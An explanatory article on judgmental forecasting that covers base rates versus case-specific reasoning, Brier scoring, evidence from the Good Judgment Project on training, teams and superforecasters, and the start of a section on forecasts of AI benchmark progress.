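# Base rates, case-specific analysis and group forecasts of AI: what improves accuracy

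## Two ways of making a forecast, and how accuracy is measured

Judgmental forecasting means assigning probabilities to future events when no formula settles the answer, such as whether a government will fall by June or whether an AI system will pass a certain test within a year. A forecaster can ask how often similar things happened before, or look at the causes and constraints of the case at hand and reason forward from those. Most people do some of each, and researchers have studied at length how best to combine them.

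AI is hard to forecast with either approach because few past events resemble the arrival of a highly capable AI system, and people who know the technology well disagree about what drives it. Groups that forecast AI usually draw on domain experts, superforecasters or a mixture of the two. Organisers choose the experts for their knowledge of the subject, while superforecasters are generalists with top accuracy records in earlier forecasting tournaments.

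### The curriculum committee

In *Beware the 'inside view'*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman describes one of his own mistakes. In the 1970s he assembled a team to write a high-school course on judgment and decision making for Israel's Ministry of Education. After about a year of Friday meetings, the team had a detailed outline and a couple of chapters. Kahneman asked everyone to write down privately how long a finished draft would take. The answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years.

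Kahneman then asked Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, about other teams that had built a curriculum from scratch. Fox could think of quite a few. He said about 40 percent of them had never finished, and the rest had taken seven to ten years from the comparable stage. When Kahneman asked how this team compared with the others, Fox said it was below average, but not by much. The team carried on anyway and finished the book eight years later. By then the ministry had lost its enthusiasm, and nobody ever used the book.

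Fox's own written estimate had been about two years, like everyone else's. In *A Short Course in Thinking About Thinking*, Kahneman (2007) said the instructive part of the story was that Fox already had all the information that showed the estimate to be ridiculous, but had never connected it with the forecast.

The team had taken the **inside view**. It forecast from the details of the case: its plan, its members, the time the first chapters took. The **outside view** is a forecast from the record of similar cases, before any look at the details of this one. The past cases that a forecaster treats as similar make up the **reference class**, here the other curriculum teams, and the **base rate** is how often the outcome occurred within that class, here 40 percent for failure. (Some forecasters say "comparison class" for reference class.)

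Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, used probability to explain why knowing a project's details well can mislead the people planning it. A building opens on time only if there are no late deliveries, strikes, freak weather or other mishaps. Each mishap is unlikely, but the chance of at least one may be large. With ten independent mishaps at 10 percent each, it is 65 percent. Planners do not intuitively grasp how these small chances combine, so their projects run late even when delays cost them money. Kahneman and Tversky called this the planning fallacy, and thought the neglect of past outcomes was "perhaps the major error of intuitive prediction".

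Their remedy kept the inside view and shrank it. An expert picks a reference class, estimates its average and spread, makes an intuitive estimate from the details of the case, and judges how well such estimates usually track outcomes. The last step moves the intuitive estimate toward the class average:

corrected estimate = class average + ρ × (intuitive estimate − class average)

Here ρ is the correlation between past predictions and outcomes. In their example, a publisher expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, while books of its type average 4,000. The publisher thinks he could pick the better seller of two manuscripts 80 percent of the time, which gives a rough ρ of 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. The corrected estimate is 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800. The forecast would be the class average if ρ were 0, because the details would be worthless, and the publisher's original estimate if ρ were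 1.

Kahneman and Tversky acknowledged that nobody had systematically evaluated the procedure. They also acknowledged that some problems, such as predicting when a cure for leukaemia will be found, have little or no relevant historical record.

Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, extended the claim from projects to decisions in general. They argued that people tend to treat each problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past, which makes their forecasts too optimistic. Whether this applies to AI was disputed early, in a mailing-list exchange preserved in Hanson (2005), *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*. The AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky held that nothing in the past was similar enough to the arrival of AI, and that anyone who looks for a reference class with an answer already in mind will find one that supports it. Robin Hanson, an economist, replied that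 inside-view forecasts fail so regularly that a rough comparison with other cases will usually beat them by a wide margin. Hanson's argument has a gap, because the planning fallacy concerns people's optimism about their own plans, and someone forecasting another company's AI system is not forecasting their own plan. The inside view may still be wrong in that case, but the direction of the error is no longer obvious.

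### One question, four techniques

People now use "outside view" for much more than base rates, including plain deference to experts. In *Taboo “Outside View”* (2021), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo wanted to drop the term for that reason. An invented question can help separate four of the techniques that people mix up. Suppose a new benchmark, a standard set of test problems for AI systems, consists of 500 engineering tasks, and the best score so far is 62 percent. Will any system reach 90 percent within twelve months?

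- **Base rate.** Suppose that 50 earlier benchmarks once stood at about 60 percent, and that on 20 of them the best score passed 90 within a year. The base rate is 40 percent.
- **Trend extrapolation** continues a measured series into the future. If the best score rose by 24 points over the past year, another 24 points would bring it to 86, just short. This uses the history of one case, where a base rate uses the outcomes of many.
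- **Analogy** is, in Kokotajlo's description, a reference class held to lower standards, with fewer cases and looser similarity. "It looks like that coding benchmark, and that one fell in five months" is an analogy.
- **A mechanistic model** sets out what causes the outcome. A simple one might hold that every doubling of the computing power behind a system adds five points, and that six doublings are on the way. That gives 92, and the answer flips to yes.

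The Good Judgment Project was a research team in the US intelligence community's forecasting tournaments of 2011 to 2015. Its early training also listed comparison classes, historical trends and mathematical models as separate items, according to *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016).

A base rate depends on the choice of class, even though it looks like the most objective of the four. Suppose ten of the 50 benchmarks appeared in the last two years, and seven of those ten passed 90 within the year. The base rate for this recent class is 70 percent. Kahneman and Tversky described the same trade-off with books. The broadest class gives the most reliable numbers but may lump unlike things together, while the narrowest makes the most natural comparison but has few cases. Here, a single different outcome would shift the rate for the recent class by ten percentage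 points and the rate for the full class by only two. But the recent class may be the better comparison, because AI in 2026 does not improve at the pace of 2020. The data don't settle which class to use, so a forecaster has to argue for one or blend them.

Three members of a forecasting group consider the question. Ruth starts from a base rate of 40 percent. She lowers her forecast to 30 because an audit found errors in 8 percent of the answer key, so even a flawless system would score about 92. Omar starts from the recent class, which has a base rate of 70 percent, and raises his forecast to 80 because a leading laboratory has announced a new model for the spring. Lin averages the two base rates to get 55, considers both pieces of news and chooses 60. Their forecasts span 50 points even though all three start with the outside view and then adjust with the inside view, a method that Kokotajlo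 (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, attributes to Philip Tetlock, a leader of that project.

Each forecaster submits a **rationale**, the written reasoning for their number. The group's **aggregate forecast** is a single number computed from the three forecasts, in this case their median, 60 percent.

Some groups also look for **cruxes**, questions whose answers would change a person's forecast on the larger question. One might be whether the benchmark's owners will correct the answer key by March. Ruth gives the larger question 60 percent if they do and 20 percent if they don't. These are **conditional forecasts**, probabilities that assume another event does or does not happen. She thinks a correction is 25 percent likely, which gives her overall forecast of 30 percent (0.25 × 60 + 0.75 × 20). The answer key is a crux for Ruth but hardly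 one for Omar, who says 85 percent with a correction and 75 percent without. Researchers have measured this by the **value of information** (how much learning the answer should improve or move one person's forecast) and the **value of discrimination** (how much it should narrow the gap between two people's forecasts).

### Scoring the forecasts

The usual measure of accuracy goes back to Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, a paper from the US Weather Bureau. The **Brier score** is the squared error of a probability forecast, summed over the possible outcomes:

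Brier score = Σ (forecast probability of the outcome − result)²

The result is 1 for the outcome that happened and 0 for every other outcome. Lower scores are better. For a yes-or-no question the sum has two terms, so scores run from 0, for a forecast that gave 100 percent to the outcome that happened, to 2, for one that gave it 0 percent. If the benchmark does reach 90 percent, the group's forecast of 60 percent scores (1 − 0.6)² + (0 − 0.4)² = 0.32.

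| Forecast | Probability of "yes" | Score if yes | Score if no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 30% | 0.98 | 0.18 |
| Lin, and the group's median | 60% | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| Omar | 80% | 0.08 | 1.28 |
| Even odds | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The median forecast scores better than the three members do on average, whether the answer is yes or no, though only slightly if it is no (0.72 against 0.73). A median isn't guaranteed to do this, but the mean of the forecasts would always score at least as well as the members' average score, because scoring uses squared errors.

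The University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* explains a second version of the score, which runs from 0 to 1. It squares only the error on "yes", which on a two-way question gives exactly half the figures above. Even odds score 0.25 on that scale and 0.5 on the other, so a Brier score of 0.25 reported without its scale could come from guessing even odds or from respectable forecasting. The Good Judgment Project kept the 0 to 2 version because, Chang and colleagues explain, the newer one works properly only for questions with two outcomes. The project also scored each forecast on every day it stood and averaged the daily scores, which rewarded forecasters for being right early.

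Statisticians call the Brier score "strictly proper", meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. If Omar believes an event is 80 percent likely and says so, his expected score is 0.8 × 0.08 + 0.2 × 1.28 = 0.32. If he reports 100 percent instead, it worsens to 0.40.

Someone who always forecasts with 80 percent confidence and is right 80 percent of the time would also score 0.32 in the long run, according to Kokotajlo. Such a person has perfect **calibration**, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Most people are less well calibrated. In the studies that Kahneman and Tversky reviewed, people gave ranges that they were 98 percent sure contained some unknown quantity. The true value typically fell outside those ranges more than 25 percent of the time, when it should have done so about 2 percent of the time. Weather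 forecasters were an exception, probably because they see the same patterns repeatedly and learn the outcome the next day. Few people who forecast AI have had that sort of practice.

A good forecaster needs more than good calibration. Someone who answers 40 percent to every question in a class with a 40 percent base rate is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.48. Someone who answers 80 percent to a third of those questions and 20 percent to the rest, and is just as well calibrated, gets a better score of 0.32. The second person is better at telling apart the events that will happen and the ones that will not, an ability that forecasting researchers call discrimination or resolution.

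Raw Brier scores can also mislead when people choose which questions to answer, as they could in the Good Judgment Project, because anyone can get a low score by sticking to easy ones. In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) therefore standardised scores within each question, comparing each forecaster with others who had answered it. Suppose the average score is 0.05 on an easy question and 0.60 on a hard one. A forecaster who scored 0.10 on the easy question did worse than average, and one who scored 0.40 on the hard question did better than average, even though 0.10 is the lower score.

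Standardised scores don't show how accurate the forecasters were overall. Measuring that requires raw scores and a benchmark. On the 199 questions Mellers and colleagues studied, a forecast that spread probability evenly over the possible answers would have scored 0.53, and the average participant scored 0.30.

### Three kinds of evidence about methods

Random assignment gives the best evidence that a method improves accuracy. Chang and colleagues randomly assigned volunteers to a short training course or to a control group without it. Because assignment was random, a difference in scores larger than chance would produce is an effect of the course. But the course taught base rates together with averaging, statistical models and common biases, so the comparison cannot show which lessons caused the difference.

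Much more of what researchers know comes from correlations across forecasters. Mellers and colleagues found a correlation of −0.23 between scores on a test of pattern recognition and Brier scores, which were standardised to remove the effect of question difficulty. Lower Brier scores are better, so the negative correlation means that people who did better on the test tended to forecast more accurately. The test accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in accuracy. Such correlations help an organiser pick forecasters, but they are weaker support for advice on how to forecast. If people who report using comparison classes are more accurate, the comparison classes may be the reason, or careful people may be more likely to use them.

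A single outcome is weak evidence about which forecast was better. The curriculum took eight years, within Fox's range of seven to ten, but Kahneman calls that accuracy "surely a fluke" which should not count as evidence for the outside view. Suppose the invented benchmark does reach 90 percent in time. Omar's score is then 0.08 and Ruth's is 0.98, a large gap in Omar's favor. But Ruth gave the event a 30 percent chance, and events with that probability happen often. The result was 2.7 times as likely on Omar's forecast as on Ruth's, so an observer who began with no preference between the two should end up about 73 percent confident that Omar's forecast was better. Twenty such questions would provide much more evidence if they were independent, but questions about AI often are not. One unexpectedly strong model can settle a dozen benchmarks in the same month, and a forecaster who was optimistic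 about one of them was probably optimistic about them all.

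## The Good Judgment Project: training, base rates and teams, 2011 to 2015

Much of the controlled evidence on how to teach forecasting comes from a competition run from 2011 to 2015 by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research arm of the US intelligence community. Five university-based groups competed to give the most accurate probabilities for questions about world events. The Good Judgment Project, run by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won. It ran experiments on its thousands of volunteers while it competed.

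The project ran for four seasons of about nine months each, with 100 to 150 questions per season. IARPA chose the questions, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 1 January 2012 and whether Moody's would downgrade Greek government debt by the end of November 2011. In the first two seasons, a question stayed open for 109 days on average, according to Mellers and colleagues, and forecasters could change their probabilities whenever they liked. Forecasters needed a bachelor's degree and took about two hours of psychological and political tests before they started. The project paid them $150 to $250 a season for taking part, regardless of their accuracy, and published rankings of the best.

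*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the experiments of the first two years. In year 1 the project randomly assigned each person to one of two training courses or to no training. It also randomly assigned them to work alone, to work alone but see the spread of other people's forecasts, or to work in teams of up to 25 who discussed the questions on a website. A further group traded in a prediction market. Outside the market there were 1,593 forecasters, about 177 for each combination of training and working method.

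Returning forecasters mostly stayed in the condition they already had, so the experiments in later years were not fully independent of the earlier ones. Some people in the year 2 control group had taken one of the training courses in year 1, which would tend to reduce the measured effect of training.

### What the courses taught

Each course in year 1 took about 45 minutes. One, probability training, taught forecasters to look for reference classes and base rates, average estimates from different sources, use statistical models where they existed and extrapolate trends with care. It also warned about common biases such as overconfidence. The project summarized this advice with the acronym CHAMP, for comparison classes, historical trends, averaging, mathematical models and predictable biases.

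Chang and colleagues illustrate the lesson about comparison classes with the intelligence failure over Iraq. In 2003, eight of 194 countries had nuclear weapons or probably had them, a base rate of about 4 percent. Adding chemical and biological weapons raises the rate to 13 percent, and looking only at the Middle East raises it to 17 percent. Policymakers took the intelligence estimate on Iraq to mean certainty, and there is no record that the analysts considered any such rate. Iraq had used chemical weapons in the 1980s, so a better comparison class would have given a higher rate. Still, Chang and colleagues think the large gap between these base rates and certainty should have made the analysts hesitate.

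The other course, scenario training, was much closer to the inside view. It taught people to question their assumptions, identify the key causal drivers, imagine the best and worst cases and consider more possible futures than came to mind at first. Intelligence agencies already trained their analysts in a similar way. The course also taught forecasters to keep the probabilities of competing outcomes from adding up to more than 100 percent, and to avoid predicting too much change. Neither paper's description of the course mentions reference classes.

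The project merged the two courses in year 2, so year 1 is the only year in which one group learned about base rates while another took a course without them. For year 3 the project rewrote the merged course around ten principles with the acronym CHAMPS KNOW. The first six covered comparison classes, hunting for information, adjusting forecasts, mathematical models, post-mortems on past forecasts and selecting which questions to answer. The other four were about politics: know the power players, the norms of institutions, other perspectives and possible wildcards. Historical trends and averaging no longer had their own letters.

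### Gains by year

Training improved accuracy in all four years. Chang and colleagues report these average Brier scores for people who worked alone (lower is better):

| Year | Course | Trained | Control | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Probability | 0.38 | 0.42 | 10% |
| 1 | Scenario | 0.38 | 0.42 | 11% |
| 2 | Merged course | 0.34 | 0.39 | 12% |
| 3 | CHAMPS KNOW | 0.32 | 0.34 | 6% |
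| 4 | CHAMPS KNOW | 0.35 | 0.38 | 7% |

The abstract gives the range as 6 to 11 percent, which leaves out the 12 percent of year 2, but the difference hardly matters. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who is 70 percent sure of every answer would score 0.42 in the long run, and one who is about 75 percent sure would score 0.38, which is about 10 percent better. That is a decent gain from less than an hour of teaching, especially as the questions ran for months afterwards.

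Chang and colleagues counted only forecasters who attempted more than 30 questions in the year. In year 1, trained people attempted fewer questions than untrained people, so the training may have affected who was counted. The cut left 152 controls, 119 people with probability training and 113 with scenario training. The 2014 analysis by Mellers and colleagues, which covered almost 1,600 people, also found clear gains from both courses, so the filter probably doesn't explain the gains that Chang and colleagues found.

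If knowing about base rates were the main reason that training worked, probability training should have done clearly better than scenario training in year 1. Among people who worked alone, it did not. In standardised scores, where lower is better, the probability group averaged −0.05, the scenario group −0.06 and the control group +0.07. But the groups were small, and the margin of error on the gap between the two courses is about ±0.06, half the size of the whole training effect, so a moderate advantage for either course could have gone unnoticed.

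In the larger sample, which included teams and people who could see the crowd's forecasts, Mellers and colleagues did find a modest but statistically significant advantage for probability training (p = .026). In the last week of a question, people who could see the crowd's forecasts scored 0.23 with probability training and 0.28 with scenario training. Teams scored 0.19 and 0.24, while people working alone scored 0.29 with either training. The difference may have arisen because probability training taught people to average, and only people who could see other forecasts had many to average. This is a guess, since people working alone also showed a gap in the middle weeks (0.36 with probability training and 0.40 with scenario training).

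Either way, people who learned to question assumptions and look for causes got most, and perhaps all, of the benefit that people who learned about base rates got. Base rates could still be useful, because the two courses could have worked for different reasons, and they shared some material. For instance, the warning against predicting too much change would often push a forecast in the same direction as a low base rate.

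Part of the gain may have come from extra effort. The control group took no course, so we don't know whether an unrelated but encouraging 45-minute lesson would also have improved forecasts. Trained forecasters returned to their questions more often, making 4.3 forecasts per question in year 3, against 1.9 in the control group. Chang and colleagues found that this extra attention accounted for part of the training effect in years 1 and 3, though not detectably in years 2 and 4. When Mellers and colleagues adjusted for when people made their first forecast and how often they updated, training still predicted better scores in both of the years they studied.

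The timing of the gains from training gives little sign that base rates in particular produced them. A base rate should be most useful when a question has just opened and there is little news, and Mellers and colleagues suggested that training might help most at that stage. In year 1, training helped in the first week, the middle two weeks and the last week. In year 2, the gain was statistically significant only in the middle weeks.

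### Base rates in the forecasters' explanations

The project's more direct evidence about base rates comes from forecasters' written explanations. In year 4, trained forecasters could tick boxes to show which of the ten principles they had used. They submitted 6,714 explanations and ticked at least one box on 69 percent of them. Only 580 explanations, fewer than one in ten, cited comparison classes.

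| Principle ticked | Explanations | Average score of the forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison classes | 580 | 0.17 |
| Mathematical and statistical models | 453 | 0.26 |
| Select the right questions | 330 | 0.26 |
| Know the power players | 1,506 | 0.36 |
| Hunt for the right information | 2,992 | 0.38 |
| Wildcards | 400 | 0.40 |
| Adjust and update | 1,239 | 0.44 |
| Norms of institutions | 847 | 0.44 |
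| Other perspectives | 531 | 0.63 |
| Post-mortem analysis | 88 | 1.04 |
| No box ticked | 2,087 | 0.37 |
| Control group | 6,622 | 0.49 |

The forecasts that came with comparison classes were by far the most accurate. Chang and colleagues then ran an analysis of variance to test whether each principle was associated with accuracy after accounting for the others. Only comparison classes were significantly associated with better scores (F = 12.28, p < .001). Post-mortems and other perspectives were associated with worse scores. When the researchers excluded those two and grouped the remaining principles, the probability principles predicted accuracy, but the political ones did not (p = .78).

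This result is less certain than it looks, because the test treated every explanation as independent although one person could submit dozens. It is also unclear how far the scores account for question difficulty. Chang and colleagues call them standardised, but standardised scores should average about zero, and every figure in the table is well above that. They look like ordinary Brier scores. If so, someone who ticked the comparison-class box mainly on easy questions would score well for that reason alone.

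Kokotajlo raised the same worry in a footnote. Chang and colleagues explain the very poor scores for post-mortems by noting that people usually write one after a bad forecast, in which case the method did not cause the error. The good scores for comparison classes could have a similar explanation, because questions with an obvious reference class may be easier. For example, there are years of monthly data on whether a currency will move by 10 percent in a month, but much less data on whether a particular dictator will accept a particular deal.

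Tick-box answers depend on what people remember or wish to say about their reasoning. To get a better measure, Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022) built a program to detect comparison classes in the forecasters' written rationales. Their paper, *What do forecasting rationales reveal about thinking patterns of top geopolitical forecasters?*, circulated earlier as *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*.

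The researchers started with 100 questions from a later IARPA tournament, held in 2019. For each question, they picked one rationale that used a comparison class and one that did not. On a question about North Korean missile tests, one forecaster might speculate about what Kim Jong Un does when he feels ignored, while another might note that the last comparable launch was in 2017. A statistical model then learned which words distinguished the two sets. "Year", "month", "past", "average" and "than" were among the most useful. Pairing rationales on the same question kept the model from learning topics instead of reasoning, for instance that any mention of gold prices means a base rate. The model then scored every other rationale from 0 to 1 for how likely it was to contain a comparison class. To check the scores, one of the researchers graded more than 300 new rationales by hand, and the grades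 correlated .52 with the model's scores.

Karvetski and colleagues' first sample was 485 people who were paid to forecast in the 2019 tournament through the online marketplace Mechanical Turk. The comparison-class score correlated .18 with accuracy, which they scored so that higher is better, and the length of the rationale correlated .12. The second sample came from the Good Judgment Project and had 1,948 forecaster-years, where one person who took part in two years counts twice. There the comparison-class score correlated .32 with accuracy, more than any other feature of the text they tested. Only year 4 allowed them to compare the program with the tick-boxes. In that year, the program's scores correlated .33 with accuracy and the forecasters' own reports .15.

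These correlations are less open to the easy-question objection than the tick-box data. In the first sample, Karvetski and colleagues compared each forecast with the consensus forecast for the same question on the same day, and in the second they standardised scores within each question. A forecaster who cites base rates on easy questions therefore gains no advantage if everyone else does well on them too. The objection still holds in part, because base rates may give a forecaster an advantage only on questions where a good reference class exists, and an average over hundreds of questions would hide the ones where they didn't help.

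### Whether base rates caused the accuracy

A correlation of .18 accounts for about 3 percent of the variation in accuracy between people, and one of .32 accounts for about 10 percent. Using base rates may not have caused even that much of the variation.

In the first sample, the comparison-class score correlated above .70 with the word count of the rationale, so it largely reflected how much people wrote. It predicted accuracy somewhat better than length alone, and the difference was statistically significant. But people who write more may also read more, care more or know more. The correlations do not adjust for intelligence or time spent, which were both associated with better accuracy in the first two years of the tournament.

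The .32 also comes from a sample that mixes different groups. In year 2, untrained people who worked alone wrote an average of 24 words and had a standardised score of −0.17, while superforecasters wrote about 60 words and scored +0.45. The superforecasters had training, strong teammates and a record of success, any of which could raise both their accuracy and their use of comparison classes. The .18 from the paid forecasters, who did not work in teams, may be closer to the usual relationship between individuals' use of comparison classes and their accuracy, though they differed from the project's volunteers in other ways.

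There is also some doubt about what the program detected. Forecasters use words like "average", "past" and "highest" when they give base rates, but also when they extrapolate trends. "The price has never been above 60 in the past year" could be the start of either. The program may have been measuring a habit of looking up past numbers, which is good but broader than finding a reference class.

Karvetski and colleagues found that trained forecasters used more comparison-class language than untrained ones, even after adjusting for the length of the rationale. Forecasters were assigned to training at random, so the training itself changed how they wrote and improved their accuracy, but the improvement could have come from using base rates or from some other part of the course. Chang and colleagues said that they had designed the course to win the tournament and left it to later research to find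 out which principles mattered. A cleaner test would give some forecasters only the instruction to start from a base rate, as researchers have since done with language models.

A later experiment came closer to separating use of the principles from accuracy, and it suggests that people can be pushed to write more about base rates without becoming much better at forecasting. In year 4 the project told some forecasters that it would judge them by how well their rationales followed the CHAMPS KNOW guidelines. Karvetski and colleagues estimate that this added about 21 words to a rationale and raised the comparison-class score by 0.02, the same amount as training. Its estimated effect on standardised accuracy was 0.04, compared with 0.09 for training. The year 4 averages show little sign of even that small gain. Trained individuals scored 0.00 if they were judged on their reasoning and 0.01 if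 they were not, while trained teams scored 0.18 and 0.21.

The superforecasters' accuracy is also hard to explain by base rates alone. Karvetski and colleagues tested how well features of a rationale could identify which group its author belonged to. The comparison-class score helped distinguish trained individuals from untrained ones (a coefficient of 1.71) and trained teams from trained individuals (1.77), but the coefficient was only 0.28 for distinguishing superforecaster teams from ordinary trained teams. Yet superforecasters were more accurate than ordinary trained teams by 0.28 of a standard deviation in year 2. Perhaps they chose better reference classes, or adjusted more sensibly afterwards. The score wouldn't reflect a better choice of reference class, because the program detects only whether a comparison class is present.

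Mellers and colleagues describe one question on which forecasters stayed close to the base rate and did badly. In September 2011 IARPA asked whether there would be a deadly confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The best forecasters began at about 20 percent, roughly the share of past four-month periods with such an incident, and lowered their estimates as the months passed without one. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44 on the question and untrained people working alone scored 1.31, both very poor results (lower is better). But a forecaster who stayed at 20 percent throughout would have scored 1.28, and a single surprise is little evidence against the method.

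### Teams, selection and updating

Working in a team had a larger effect than training. Mellers and colleagues compared average Brier scores at different points in the life of a question, and the year 2 figures show the difference:

| Group in year 2 | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Team, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
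| Team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecaster team | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Because the project assigned people to teams at random, the gap between ordinary teams and people working alone is good evidence that being on a team improved accuracy. This is the combined effect of letting members share news, compare reasons and criticise each other's forecasts, and of giving them extra instruction on how to do this well. Seeing other people's forecasts accounts for only some of the benefit. In year 1, people who saw the spread of the crowd's forecasts were more accurate than those who saw nothing, and teams were more accurate than both. Team members who posted more comments also tended to be more accurate, with correlations of about −.2 with the Brier score, though this may be because keen forecasters comment more.

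Training did less for people who were already in teams. In the first week trained teams scored slightly worse than untrained ones, and in the last week there was no difference. Teammates may provide some of what the course taught, such as a second estimate to average with or an objection to an overconfident forecast. Mellers and colleagues report that teams were taught to explain their forecasts and offer constructive criticism, but don't mention a search for cruxes, so the teams' success doesn't test that method.

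Selection produced the largest gap. After year 1 the project put the top 2 percent of forecasters, 60 people, in five teams of 12. In year 2 these first superforecasters beat every other group by a wide margin. If their year 1 results had been luck, their scores would have fallen back toward the average. According to Kokotajlo, about 70 percent of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next. Over all four years, superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than ordinary forecasters looking 100 days ahead.

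The project did not choose superforecasters at random, so their results reflect a mix of talent, strong teammates and effort. They made 7.8 forecasts per question in year 2, while members of ordinary teams made 1.6. Karvetski and colleagues tried to separate these effects with a regression across all four years. Training added 0.09 standard deviations of accuracy, teamwork added 0.18 and superforecaster status added a further 0.23. The last figure includes any benefit from working with other excellent forecasters.

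Frequent updating was the strongest single correlate of accuracy in the first two years. In their 2015 paper, Mellers and colleagues found a correlation of −.49 between the number of forecasts a person made per question and their standardised Brier score. The correlation was −.30 for time spent on a question before forecasting, −.30 for teamwork and −.17 for training. Some of the advantage from updating follows almost automatically from daily scoring, because anyone who ignored the news for two months was scored on an outdated forecast every day. Forecasts of 100 percent were right only about 70 percent of the time when made early in a question, compared with about 90 percent when made near the end. When the researchers scored only people's first forecasts, the link with updating disappeared and the other links remained, which suggests that frequent updating keeps a forecast current but is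 not a sign of a better initial judgment.

The size of a forecaster's updates seems to be a sign of skill. In *Small steps to accuracy*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020) examined more than 400,000 forecasts on almost 500 questions from the tournament. They measured how often people changed their forecasts and by how much. Someone who goes from 25 percent to 45 and then to 9 has an average update of 28 points. The most accurate forecasters made many small changes, while less skilled ones tended to re-enter the same number or make occasional large jumps. Those who moved in small steps were more accurate because their initial forecasts were better, which left them less to correct.

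Starting from a base rate could explain this. Atanasov and colleagues suggest that people overreact when they drop stable information such as base rates in favour of striking but unreliable details about the case. In a footnote, though, they call the value of base rates in real-world forecasting an open question. The researchers wrote in Scientific American that forecasters randomly assigned to the one-hour training course updated in smaller and more frequent steps than the control group and were more accurate. In the journal paper, they found that step size accounted for some of the training's effect on accuracy. The project never randomly assigned anyone to take small steps, so the evidence that smaller steps improved accuracy is weaker than the evidence that training did.

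Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Information, Noise*, looked for something that training, teamwork and selection had in common. They divided forecasting error into three parts, and explained them with an example in which someone tosses a fair coin twice and forecasters predict the chance of two heads. The base rate is 25 percent. A forecaster who learns the result of the first toss has real information, and should say 0 percent after a tail and 50 after a head. One who reacts in the same way to some unrelated toss is adding noise. One who wrongly believes that the coin lands heads 60 percent of the time has a bias, and says 36 percent. Their long-run Brier scores are easy to work out:

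| Forecaster | Forecast | Long-run Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the first toss | 0% or 50% | 0.25 |
| Uses only the base rate | 25% | 0.375 |
| Has the wrong idea of the coin | 36% | 0.40 |
| Reacts to an unrelated toss | 0% or 50% | 0.50 |

The noisy forecaster does worst, and would do much better using the base rate and ignoring the toss. Real forecasters cannot easily tell which tosses are unrelated to the outcome. In the statistical model, bias is the average error in how forecasters read the evidence, information is the part of their reading that varies with the outcome, and noise is the remaining variation.

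Satopää and colleagues found that all three methods improved accuracy mainly by reducing noise, even the training designed to remove biases. In INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, they attributed about half of the improvement to noise reduction. Only teamwork reduced bias. The reduction in noise fits the idea that base rates help by giving people a steady starting point, so they react less to irrelevant details. But averaging and thinking a bit longer before answering also reduce noise, so this finding doesn't isolate the effect of base rates either.

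### From geopolitical questions to AI

The tournament's questions resemble some AI questions more than others. They had clear answers, usually within a year, and forecasters saw their scores as questions closed. Mellers and colleagues (2015) cite two conditions for developing skill at any task: an environment regular enough to learn from and the chance to practise. Tournament forecasters had both. A question about whether a benchmark score will pass some level in six months is fairly similar, because it can be compared with earlier benchmarks and the answer comes soon, but someone forecasting the arrival of human-level AI gets no such practice.

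Few of the questions were about technology. In the 2019 tournament that Karvetski and colleagues used for their first sample, 15 of the 399 questions were about technology. The examples they give are a nuclear accident and a deal between two Italian telecommunications companies. About 70 percent of the questions were about politics and international relations. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament later asked superforecasters about AI directly.

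The time horizon may matter even more than the subject. In an earlier study of expert political forecasts, Tetlock found that accuracy fell toward chance about five years out. A superforecaster whom Kokotajlo interviewed guessed that the falling price of computer hardware would be fairly easy to predict and the appearance of new technologies very difficult. Kokotajlo accepts that the project's results don't directly show whether reference classes work for advanced AI. He still recommends using the outside view far more than comes naturally, because the project's methods seem to him to be general skills for finding the truth. As evidence, he notes that people who did well on one type of question tended to do well on others, across regions, question formats and lengths of time. However, all of those questions came from the same geopolitical tournaments.

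AI also changes faster than most of what IARPA asked about. Governments and borders usually last through a three-month period, so the advice to stay near the historical rate and not predict too much change often helps. The same advice could mislead someone forecasting AI benchmarks if the historical rate comes from a period of slower progress. In the invented benchmark question, the base rate was 40 percent for all earlier benchmarks and 70 percent for the recent ones. Ruth and Omar would have learned from the course to consider both classes and perhaps average them, as Lin did. The project never tested whether averaging is more accurate than using the more recent class.

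## Forecasting scores on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks, 2021 to 2023

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, opened a forecasting contest on AI benchmarks. Forecasters predicted the best score that any AI system would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. They expected far too little progress on two of them, MATH and MMLU. AI systems have since saturated both, meaning that top scores are too close to the maximum to distinguish one system from another. Some of the people involved published their reasoning, so readers can check which parts of it were wrong.

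### What the benchmarks measure

For *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021), Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues collected 12,500 problems from high-school mathematics competitions. In one problem, Tom has a red marble, a green one, a blue one and three identical yellow ones, and the solver must find how many different pairs he can choose (the answer is seven). Only the final answer counts. The researchers gave 20 of the problems to each of six university students, who had an hour and did their calculations by hand. A student who disliked mathematics solved 40 percent, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad solved 90 percent.

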